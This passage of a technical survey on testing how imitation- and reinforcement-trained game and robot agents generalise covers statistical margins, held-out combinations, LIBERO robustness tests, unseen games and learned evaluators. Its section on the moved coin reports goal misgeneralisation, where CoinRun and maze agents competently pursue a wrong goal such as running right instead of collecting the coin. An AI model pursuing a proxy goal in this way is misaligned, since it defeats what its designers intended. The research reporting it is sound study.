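In Miner, the same networks scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but only half as much as random play when they always took the most probable one. Neither rule is always better, since taking the most probable action worked best in FruitBot. Keshari did not isolate the cause of the low scores, but one plausible reason is that an agent that always takes its most probable action can repeat a failing move indefinitely, while an agent that samples will eventually try something else. An agent in Labyrinth could get stuck this way after walking into a wall, because the image stays the same and a policy that sees only the current image would choose the same move again.

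Heist shows that a gap can be misleading without a baseline. With sampled actions, the gap was 1.54 after eight million training steps and 3.94 after 25 million, in a run that also used more copies of the game in parallel. The score in training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, while the score in new levels barely changed, from 2.88 to 3.00, so the larger gap does not show that generalisation got worse. Keshari could not distinguish either new-level score from random play. With the most probable actions, the gap at eight million steps was only 0.71, but the scores in training and new levels were both below random play.

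*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that behavioural cloning scored 2.1 on new levels of heist and 4.68 on new levels of miner. The heist score is below Keshari's baseline for random play, and the miner score is four times the baseline for that game. The two studies used different test set-ups, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

Researchers often leave the choice of rule to their software. Keshari examined the code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven sampled the actions of agents of this type, but nine did not set this explicitly in the code that runs the test. The choice probably matters for many imitation-trained agents too, because a policy that copies many different people will often spread its probability over several actions, which is when the two rules can differ most. In StarPilot, where Keshari's policies were the least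 spread out, both rules gave similar scores.

Random play is easy to beat, and Keshari's agents were weak by Procgen's standards, so doing better than random does not mean they were competent. An agent trained without seeing the screen is a stricter baseline, and Cobbe and colleagues used one to set the bottom of their scoring scale. DeepMind's Playroom agent without vision is a similar baseline, and the plain cloned agent clearly beat it.

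### How much a finite test can establish

Any test samples only a few of the worlds that a generator can produce. If an agent acts once in each of $n$ independently drawn worlds and succeeds in a fraction $p$ of them, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 3 percentage points for 1,000 episodes, 10 points for 100 and about 30 points for ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for drawing conclusions about single tasks. The formula for this margin is unreliable for very small tests and for success rates near 0 or 100%, where the Wilson interval is more reliable. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

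A generalisation gap is less certain than either of the two scores it is calculated from. With 1,000 training worlds and 1,000 test worlds, and success near 50% in both, the gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap could therefore easily be zero.

These margins assume that every episode takes place in a different world. Suppose researchers instead run ten episodes in each of 100 ProcTHOR houses. Some houses are easier than others, so ten episodes in the same house provide less information than ten in different houses. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the usual correction for clustered data, which *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) credits to Kish. If each house has $m$ episodes and the correlation between outcomes in the same house is $\rho$, then $n$ episodes are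 worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 means, for an agent that succeeds half the time overall, that its success rate in individual houses has a standard deviation of about 27 points. The table shows the effect on three possible tests.

| Houses | Episodes per house | Total episodes | Effective episodes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
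| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same houses hardly reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 1,000 episodes over more houses halves it. Procgen levels respond to the same actions in the same way every time, so repeating a level adds no information if the agent always takes its most probable action. Keshari ran 384 test episodes per agent, but on only 100 held-out levels.

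Researchers can estimate the effect of clustering from their results, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate standard errors that account for it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each robot policy three times in each of 2,000 starting scenes, then computed margins of error by resampling whole scenes instead of treating the 6,000 runs as independent. The unit to count depends on the claim. For example, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials.

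Researchers comparing two agents should reuse the same seeds so that both run in the same worlds and neither gets easier ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 matched pairs of trials are enough to detect a difference of 20 points with conventional reliability, whereas two separate samples would require more. Even with matched worlds, the result can depend on which worlds the researchers draw. Keshari compared two types of network on three random draws of new heist levels. The $p$-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher with only one draw might or might not have found a significant difference.

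More test worlds can't make up for too few training runs. A test in 10,000 worlds gives a precise score for one trained network, but another network trained in the same way may score differently. CoinRun's developers allowed for this by averaging scores over five training runs, each with its own levels.

Researchers need more test worlds to detect rarer failures. Suppose an agent is tested once in each of 300 independent worlds and never fails. If its true failure rate were $q$, the probability of this result would be $(1-q)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1%. Researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 worlds without a failure.

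This limit applies to the average over all worlds, so the agent may still fail every time in some unusual ones. If one house in 1,000 has a layout in which the agent always fails, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 test houses has that layout. The limit also holds only for the generator and settings that produced the test worlds. For example, 300 successes in Playrooms with walls of up to 10 metres put no limit on how often the agent would fail in a room with a 12-metre wall.

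## Testing on combinations and worlds outside the training range

Some features stay the same in every world a generator builds. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "collect the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same actions. The agent that trained on 16,000 levels and solved 97.8% of new ones could have been following either rule. More test levels from the same generator would not show which rule it had learned; that requires levels with the coin somewhere else.

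### Controlled factors and random draws

Kirk and colleagues argue that relying on procedural generation alone holds back research on generalisation. A seed is a poor experimental control because changing it changes everything at once. Researchers can choose how many seeds to train on, but they can't use seeds to control how the test worlds differ from the training worlds. If they can set factors such as wall length and object colour directly, they can choose what kind of generalisation to test. In the Playroom, they might train on walls of 6 to 7 and 9 to 10 metres and test on 8 metres, which is interpolation. They might also test a new pairing of a familiar colour and a familiar object. A test on a 12-metre wall would be extrapolation. An agent could pass the first two tests and fail the third, and researchers could not predict this from its score on new seeds.

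Random draws still have advantages over controlled tests. Researchers choose which factors to control, so a controlled test finds only the correlations that somebody suspected. A new random draw varies everything the generator can vary, and may reveal a failure that depends on three factors together. Random draws also estimate the success rate over all the worlds the generator can produce, whereas a score on rooms with orange ducks is harder to interpret unless we know how often users will ask for orange ducks. Finally, withholding data means training a new agent for each test. Testing all 230 pairs of small object and colour in the Playroom one by one would take 230 training runs.

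Researchers can combine the approaches by fixing one factor and letting the generator vary the rest. Kirk and colleagues favour benchmarks that allow this, and DeepMind did it with orange ducks in the Playroom.

### The orange ducks

DeepMind picked one combination of object and colour at random, the orange duck, and removed it from the agent's training. The game engine can list the contents of any room, so the group could find and drop every episode that contained an orange duck, about 23,000 in all, whether or not the players had mentioned it. The group also kept orange ducks out of the rooms where the agent practised. Other orange objects and ducks in other colours stayed.

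The group then compared an agent trained this way with one trained on all the data. Both learned by behavioural cloning with the auxiliary losses and practised against a discriminator. In the lifting test, each agent was told "Lift an orange duck" in randomly arranged rooms that contained at least one orange duck and ducks in other colours. In the colour test, it had to answer "What colour is the duck?" in a room with a single orange duck. The agent that had never seen an orange duck did almost as well as the other on both tests. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the group takes this as evidence of "powerful combinatorial generalisation capabilities" and expects similar results for other combinations.

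The agent combined what it knew about ducks with what it knew about orange. But leaving out one pair is about the easiest test of this ability, because the training data still contained the other 229 pairs. If the generator draws small objects evenly and independently, about 27% of the remaining rooms had a duck in another colour, and about 54% had some other small orange object. The image classifiers of Uselis and colleagues mostly did well on missing combinations even when their training data covered the possible combinations much less thoroughly.

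The object-in-view loss also trained the agent to recognise objects from names that pair a colour with a type. This is close to the skill being tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether cloning alone would have been enough.

The lifting test may also have been easier than it looks. An agent that lifted any duck it saw would often have failed, because there were always ducks in other colours. DeepMind does not mention making sure that there were other orange objects too. In a room where the duck was the only orange object, an agent could have succeeded by lifting whatever was orange, regardless of its shape.

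A harder version would withhold a third of all the pairs, or every duck that wasn't blue. If the agent only saw blue ducks, it would have little reason to learn that a duck's shape and colour are separate. Another test could withhold a combination of action and object, such as putting a duck on a bed, while keeping all other uses of ducks and beds.

### Learning to position objects from few examples

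In another experiment, DeepMind limited the training data for one kind of task instead of one object. It separated out the episodes whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place", then trained agents on an eighth, a quarter, half or all of them, either alone or together with the rest of the data. It tested these agents on positioning objects.

With an eighth of the positioning episodes and all the other data, the agent reached 60% of the performance it had with the full dataset. With the positioning data alone, it reached 7% of that performance. Neither figure is a success rate. The agent also performed better with an eighth of the positioning episodes plus the other data than with all the positioning episodes alone.

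To put a robot on a bed, an agent must find the robot, walk to it and pick it up. Players did the same when asked to lift or bring things, so the other episodes contained most of the task's steps. More simply, some of the gain may arise because an agent trained only on positioning episodes has seen far fewer rooms and may be worse at seeing and moving in general.

The experiment measures how much less data a task needs when other tasks share its parts. It is weaker evidence about tasks that are missing from the training data altogether, because even the agent with the least data had some examples of positioning to copy.

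### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning on levels with the coin in its usual place. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

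This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour, $\tau$. Perhaps it comes from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or perhaps from a "device" $d$, a policy that nobody optimised for anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

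The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the changed worlds and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. For example, running straight to the far wall past every obstacle is much more likely under a policy that optimises a reward for reaching the wall than under an arbitrary policy. Langosco and colleagues calculated $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ in a simple grid world. In the games, they instead looked for a plausible alternative goal that would explain the agent's behaviour.

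Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, little more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent probably did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When it missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

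When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. They improved even though little reward was at stake. If an agent that ignores a moved coin still gets it 55% of the time, it loses less than 1% of the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere in the test levels.

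Agents in other games needed more varied training. In one maze game, agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. These agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it. This suggests that they relied mainly on colour. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the training mazes gave no indication of whether colour or shape mattered.

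All these agents learned from rewards, but cloning has the same ambiguity. If an expert runs right and picks up the coin at the end, a policy can fit the recording perfectly by learning either rule. Xing and colleagues saw something similar in their imitation-trained robot, which often carried out the wrong instruction when they swapped the camera viewpoints.

### Changing one factor at a time in robot tests

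Researchers now run many such tests on imitation-trained robot policies, often by altering LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The best policies succeed well over 90% of the time on LIBERO's four task suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), such scores largely reflect "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set". In other words, a policy may have learned which movements go with which scene without learning to follow instructions.

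*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robustness by changing seven factors: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. The table gives success rates in per cent for three policies. OpenVLA is an early open robot policy, and OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of it. MCF-Proto is a newer design from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

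| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 66.0 |
| Instruction wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

The two newer policies perform well when lighting and background change. They perform worse with a different camera position or starting pose, both of which alter the geometric relation between the camera image and the arm movement required. A new starting pose also puts the arm off the demonstrators' path from the first step, much as a policy's own mistakes would later in an episode.

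MCF-Proto improved most on these two factors. Most policies represent movements in fixed coordinates, so reaching for the same cup requires different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. MCF-Proto uses a local frame that depends on its observations, which gives similar movements more similar representations.

With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite. The tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. In the Object suite, the visible objects may be enough to identify the task. If so, a policy that ignored language completely could still score very well, because rewording would not affect it. To detect this, a tester has to change the task in the instruction but keep the scene the same.

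Gains on one factor often fail to carry over to others. The policy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* coped better than other policies with visual changes but still had trouble with instructions and starting poses.

Better policies have narrowed the overall gap without closing it. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated ABot-M0, a policy built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 episodes of the original tasks and, without further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 altered versions in LIBERO-Plus. The drop was largest in the Goal suite, from 97.6% to 75.4%. The altered versions come from only 40 tasks, so they provide much better evidence about changes to those tasks than about new ones. *RoboSeed* also warns that the types of change differ in difficulty, so a lower score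 for one factor does not prove that the policy is more sensitive to it. For example, a lower score for camera changes may only reflect how far the testers moved the camera.

Policies also differ in how well they do on the unaltered tasks, so the *LIBERO-MOR* suite (November 2026) measures each policy against its own score on those tasks. ABot-M0 keeps about 83% of its original success rate. The original success rate is worth reporting alongside the percentage kept, because a policy that drops from 20% to 18% keeps 90% of its success rate but still fails most of the time.

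Testing factors separately can make a policy look more reliable than it would be in practice, where several things usually change together. If each of the seven changes caused failures independently, MCF-Proto would succeed with all seven present about 23% of the time, the product of its scores, although its lowest single score is 66%. The true figure could be higher if the same few tasks account for most of the failures, or lower if the changes make one another worse. Measuring it requires a test that varies the factors together, as random draws do.

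### Games absent from training

Some researchers go further and test an agent in a game it has never played. How much of that game is new to the agent varies between studies.

DeepMind built SIMA 2 by fine-tuning a small version of its Gemini model, mostly on recordings of people playing. It then trained the agent further by reinforcement learning in some of the same virtual worlds, including the Playhouse. DeepMind's tests in these worlds start each task from a saved position that is not in the training data, but the agent has trained with the same maps, menus and items. For a harder test, DeepMind kept two games out of both stages of training.

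One was ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. Its visuals, menus and rules were new to the agent, though it shares activities such as gathering wood and crafting tools with the training games. ASKA came out in an early version in June 2024, and DeepMind chose it partly because Gemini was unlikely to know much about it. The other game was Minecraft, which Gemini knows from the many texts published about it, so it was "unseen" only in that the agent had not been trained to play it. Background knowledge is not enough by itself, since two Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in SIMA 2's training worlds.

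In Minecraft, *SIMA 2* reports success on 26 of 50 kinds of task, such as mining coal and fighting zombies, while the earlier agent SIMA 1 managed two. This count may overstate the agent's ability. DeepMind tested each task in 15 differently seeded worlds, and if one success was enough for a task to count, a task the agent completed 5% of the time had a 54% chance of being included. On average success, a stricter measure, SIMA 2 still beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both games.

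DeepMind also recruited people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. It gave them written instructions on the controls and counted only their first attempts, since they learned how a game worked within two or three tasks. They succeeded on about 19% of attempts at a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of attempts at 25 ASKA tasks. DeepMind concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a human beginner, but cautions against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

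In a third game, The Gunk, the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool unlike anything in SIMA 2's training. The agent played through the first 15 to 20 minutes as a person gave it instructions. It worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the mouse button. DeepMind ended the test there and reports no success rate, so the test shows that the agent can use an unfamiliar tool but not how reliably.

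*Lumine* (2025) tested an agent trained mainly on the game Genshin Impact on tasks that differed from its training data to varying degrees. The agent completed later parts of the story that were in its general training data but not in the data used to teach it to reason. It then travelled to Liyue, a region absent from all its training data, and finished the first hour-long mission there. It also played two other games without further training, completing a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours.

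Its successor came out in December 2026. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. The agent sees only the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives 27.3 hours for an average player. The agent also finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion that was absent from its training.

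An expansion adds new places, characters and missions but keeps the same controls and menus and similar combat, which Lumine 2 had presumably practised in the base game. Phantom Liberty is therefore a severe test of whether the agent can follow a long, unfamiliar story, but a much milder test of whether it can learn new controls. The agent's progress in Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero is better evidence of whether it can learn new controls, because both games were entirely absent from its training. Even then, the agent may know something about a game before playing it. Faisal reports that it is based on Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with general pretraining, which may have included players' guides.

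Finishing a story also differs from succeeding in a short Playroom task. Games like these usually return a player who dies to a recent checkpoint, so most mistakes only delay the player. An agent can make many errors in 24 hours and still reach the end, as long as it eventually does something different. Lumine 2 evidently recovers from its errors often enough, which is impressive for unfamiliar missions. Zou finds that low-level control is no longer the main obstacle, and that the recurring failures involve memory and learning from recent experience.

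Each game is also a single world that its developers designed by hand. Researchers can't sample more expansions like Phantom Liberty from the same distribution, as they can with Playrooms, so they have no simple way to put a margin of error on how the agent would do in the next expansion.

### Worlds made by a learned model

A learned world model could provide any number of unfamiliar worlds. It is a neural network that generates the next image from the previous ones and the player's actions, without hand-written rules for rooms or objects. DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a world from a text description or a starting image and responds to keyboard and mouse controls in real time.

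DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in a range of photorealistic natural and urban worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent had learned to act only in video games and research simulations, yet it could walk to landmarks and other points of interest. It did particularly well at navigation, but the *SIMA 2* paper describes these tests in words and pictures, without success rates. The navigation results also don't show how well the agent would handle tools or menus in such worlds.

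Newly generated scenes cannot have been in the training data, as DeepMind points out, but the same is true of almost every new Playroom. The change from game graphics to realistic images is more important, though these images were new only to the part of the training that taught the agent to act, since Gemini had already learned from ordinary images.

Learned worlds are convenient for controlled tests because a tester can ask for the same street at night or in the rain. But the model may also change other things, such as the position of a door, so it offers less control than a generator with explicit settings. Scoring is also harder, because the Playroom's engine records the position of every object and a learned model does not. A person or another program therefore has to judge success from the images. And if an object vanishes when the agent looks away, the fault may be in the world rather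 than the agent.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor in October 2026 with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. SIMA 2's published tests all predate it, and it is unclear whether anyone has yet tested an agent in Genie 4.

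## Scoring what the agent does instead of how well it predicts actions

How well an agent predicts a demonstrator's actions is often a poor guide to how well it will do when it acts. Predictions are much easier to score, though. Researchers feed held-out recordings to the network and measure how much probability it assigns to each action the demonstrator took. They can do this with the code that computes the training loss, without a simulator. Scoring what the agent does takes longer, because it has to be run in hundreds of worlds and a person or a program then has to decide whether it succeeded.

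### What held-out recordings leave out

On a held-out recording, a policy that would look away from the blue keyboard too soon makes one wrong prediction. Its next input is still the player's recorded view, with the keyboard in the middle, so the mistake doesn't lead it into an unfamiliar situation. The score therefore reflects new draws but not policy-induced shift.

The score also gives every step the same weight. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, points out that a grab may happen only once in an interaction, among many steps where the player does nothing. A policy that predicts the idle steps well and the grab badly can score well on average and still fail the task.

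DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* compared two agents that had learned only from recordings with two that had also practised in the Playroom against a discriminator. On the validation episodes, both agents that had practised gave the players' actions lower probability than either of the others did. Yet they did better on most scripted tasks, and human raters judged them successful more often. The paper concludes that prediction scores help to reveal overfitting but are unreliable for judging how well an agent carries out instructions.

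DeepMind does not explain why practice made the predictions worse. One plausible reason is that players do the same thing in many ways, and cloning trains the policy to spread its probability over all of them. An agent that practises may settle on one way that works and give low probability to the others, so its logarithmic loss is high when a player uses one of them.

### Robots that never start

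Held-out error can be a misleading measure of how well a robot policy performs. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 runs on a real arm. For each kind of policy, lower error correlated with more success, but no more closely than the number of training demonstrations did. Among policies of one kind trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would do better.

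Prediction error was an even worse guide when comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 training demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often (a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success). Part of this correlation arose because Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future, where errors are larger. But the policy with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

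In 96% of that policy's runs, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this, because the demonstrator moved in every one. The recordings began with a short idle period, when the correct prediction was to stay still, so a policy that never moved scored well there. When Cowling cut this period from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The policy had learned to stay still when the arm was at rest, much like the car that keeps braking once it has braked.

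SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ allow a fairer comparison because Cowling scored both over the next 50 steps. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11. In runs where the arm moved, their success rates were also close, at 71% and 73%. Over all runs, SmolVLA succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 73% for $\pi_{0.5}$. The gap was almost entirely due to SmolVLA often failing to start. Held-out error was therefore informative about the part of the task that the recordings covered.

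The study covers one task on one arm, and the room was dimmer during testing than during recording. With the same trained networks, the diffusion policy started in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Some of the failures to start were therefore due to the dimmer light, which was also absent from the held-out recordings.

For some policies, the training loss is misleading even as a measure of prediction. A diffusion policy learns to remove noise that developers have added to demonstrations, and its loss averages the error over all noise levels. In Cowling's training runs, this loss rose two- to fivefold on held-out demonstrations, while the error of the actions the policies finally chose stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have ended training far too early. Cowling still recommends using the error of the final actions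 to decide when to stop training and to catch broken runs.

Researchers can also improve the offline score. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the parts of each demonstration where precision matters, such as a grasp, and ignores errors elsewhere. It also allows for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated robot policies, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.87 with this measure and −0.61 with the ordinary one (−1 would be ideal). On tasks absent from training, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.36.

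This helps with the problem of equal weights but not with policy-induced shift. The policy still receives observations in which the demonstrator's gripper has already reached the object, so a policy that would never have reached it can score well. Huang and colleagues do not propose their measure as a replacement for running the policy on the robot.

### Six tasks that the game engine can score

DeepMind wrote six simple tasks that the Playroom's engine can score automatically, each with a fixed form of instruction or question, such as "Put an X near a Y". It typically ran an agent for 1,000 episodes per task, with a new random arrangement each time. The table gives percentage success rates for people, the best agent, the plain cloned agent and a cloned agent without vision.

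| Task | What counts as success | People | Best agent | Cloning | No vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Coming within 1 metre of the target in 30 seconds | 84 | 69 | 35 | 17 |
| Lift | Lifting the right type of object above 1 metre without picking up another type | 93 | 79 | 13 | 0 |
| Position | Getting two types of object within 1 metre of each other | 65 | 37 | 14 | 2 |
| Colour | Naming an accepted colour | 73 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
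| Existence | Answering yes or no correctly | 80 | 72 | 59 | 56 |
| Count | Giving the right number, from zero to five | 85 | 28 | 27 | 28 |

The best agent clearly learned to lift things but showed no sign of having learned to count, a difference that an average over the six tasks would hide. It scored 28% on counting, the same as an agent that could not see the room. That agent could do fairly well by guessing because most of the answers were zero, one or two.

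People also failed these easy tasks more often than expected, partly because their criteria for success differed from the program's. In other cases, the position rule is too generous. It ends the episode with a success as soon as the two objects are close enough, so an agent told to put a ball near the table could succeed by carrying the ball past it. An agent that received no instructions scored 12%.

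Scripted scores become even less trustworthy once developers train agents on them. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the DeepMind team trained agents in the Playhouse using scores from the scripted tasks as rewards. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on the far more varied instructions that people had made up.

### People as judges

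Human raters can judge a much wider range of instructions. DeepMind had them watch videos of agents responding to replayed human setters. The raters could work faster than real time by skipping back and forth, which let DeepMind collect about 10,000 rated episodes per agent.

The best agent succeeded in 57.02% of these episodes, nearly three times the plain cloned agent's rate. A version that practised without replayed human setters succeeded in 46.80%. Individual raters agreed with the majority on about 88% of the human solvers' episodes, so even a perfect agent might score below 100%.

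A replayed setter can't react. It may walk into the agent's path or knock over an object the agent needs, and it can't answer a question. DeepMind had to leave out two prompts, one of which asked the solver to hand something over.

Live tests avoid this problem. A person played the setter, gave the agent an instruction and watched it act, and raters later judged the recording. The best agent succeeded 59.01% of the time, about two points more than with replayed setters. DeepMind suggests that people may have stayed out of the agent's way. All four agents in the live test ranked in the same order as before, with similar scores, so the replayed setters had distorted the results very little.

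Live testing has its own weaknesses. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes weak agents look better than they are. Researchers also can't control which instructions people give, and the testing is slow. In the Playhouse, DeepMind tested each agent in about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or more than 180 hours of play.

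### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind designed the Standardised Test Suite in 2022 to get most of the benefits of live testing at a lower cost. It gives every agent the same situations, taken from human play in the Playhouse:

1. Researchers choose interactions from recordings that the agents did not train on. The original suite had ten for each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions, with a range of difficulty.
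2. The simulator restores the original world and replays the interaction up to a chosen point, such as the moment when the setter gives an instruction. The agent receives everything the human solver saw, but the solver's recorded actions control its body.
3. The agent takes over and acts for a fixed time, while the setter stands still.
4. The researchers repeat the replay and handover ten times for each scenario, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. This produces 1,600 continuations per agent.
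5. Raters watch the videos and mark the first moment of success or failure.
6. The researchers rank the agents by the percentage of continuations that succeeded.

The rankings agreed well with those from live sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.46 for prediction scores. The suite took less than a sixth of the human time of live testing, and DeepMind could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer raters. DeepMind could also use it to test agents that were too slow to play in real time.

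These percentages need careful interpretation. Ordinary human players scored only about 73%, although experts came close to 100%. DeepMind reviewed 100 human attempts marked as failures and attributed 41 of them to rater mistakes, very strict standards or ambiguous cases. Ten continuations of one scenario also provide less information than ten different scenarios, just as repeated episodes in one house provide less than episodes in different houses.

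The suite's biggest limitation for studying unseen states is that a person plays the first part of every episode. At the handover, the agent is where a competent player would be, with a history of sensible behaviour in its memory. If the player has already reached the shelf by then, the test can't show that the agent would have got lost on the way. The agent's mistakes can compound only after the handover. In a live session, by contrast, the agent receives 3.5 instructions on average and has to start the second from the state it left after the first, including the effects of any mistakes.

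For the 2022 follow-up, DeepMind built a suite of 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to give agents difficult instructions. Some of these presumably begin in situations that an agent had created, though not necessarily the agent being tested.

Because the setter is inactive, the method cannot test two-way conversation or handing things over. It also requires a simulator that can restore an earlier moment exactly, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

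### Learned evaluators

Raters are still the main expense, so DeepMind also trained a network, the evaluator, to replace them. It receives an instruction and 32 images from the episode and estimates the probability that the solver succeeded. The evaluator learned only from human instruction-following episodes, 93.27% of which raters had marked as successes. DeepMind therefore scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. A program that always answered "success" would be right 93% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

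The evaluator itself had trouble with unfamiliar data, scoring 82.17% on new human episodes but only 62.47% on the best agent's. Additional human raters averaged about 90%. Human episodes ended soon after the task was complete, while agents kept acting for a fixed time, so successes in agents' videos tended to come earlier and be followed by more irrelevant behaviour. Agents probably also fail in ways that people seldom do.

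Even so, the evaluator's estimates of each agent's overall success rate were close to the human ratings, with an $R^2$ of 0.923 across many versions of the agent. To see how both results can be true, let $S$ be an agent's true success rate, $p_1$ the share of its successes that the evaluator recognises, and $p_0$ the share of its failures that the evaluator mistakes for successes. The estimated success rate is then

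$$\hat S = S\,p_1+(1-S)\,p_0.$$

Suppose $S$ is 55%, $p_1$ is 66% and $p_0$ is 41%. The balanced accuracy is then 62.5%, about what DeepMind found for its best agent, but $\hat S$ still comes to 55% because the two kinds of error cancel out. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ were the same for every agent, a true improvement of ten points would raise the estimate by only 2.5. DeepMind found a nearly one-to-one relation between $\hat S$ and $S$, so the error rates must have varied between agents in a way that kept the estimates about right. This might not hold for a very different agent, and the evaluator is too inaccurate to judge single episodes.

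Training evaluators on agents' episodes as well as people's helps considerably. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained two evaluators on 546,887 episodes, including agents' attempts at the Standardised Test Suite. One was a purpose-built network, and the other was Flamingo, a vision-language model pretrained on large amounts of images and text. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent on tasks that involve movement, where human raters scored about 88%.

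| Test episodes | Purpose-built network | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training episodes | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9 | 59.3 |

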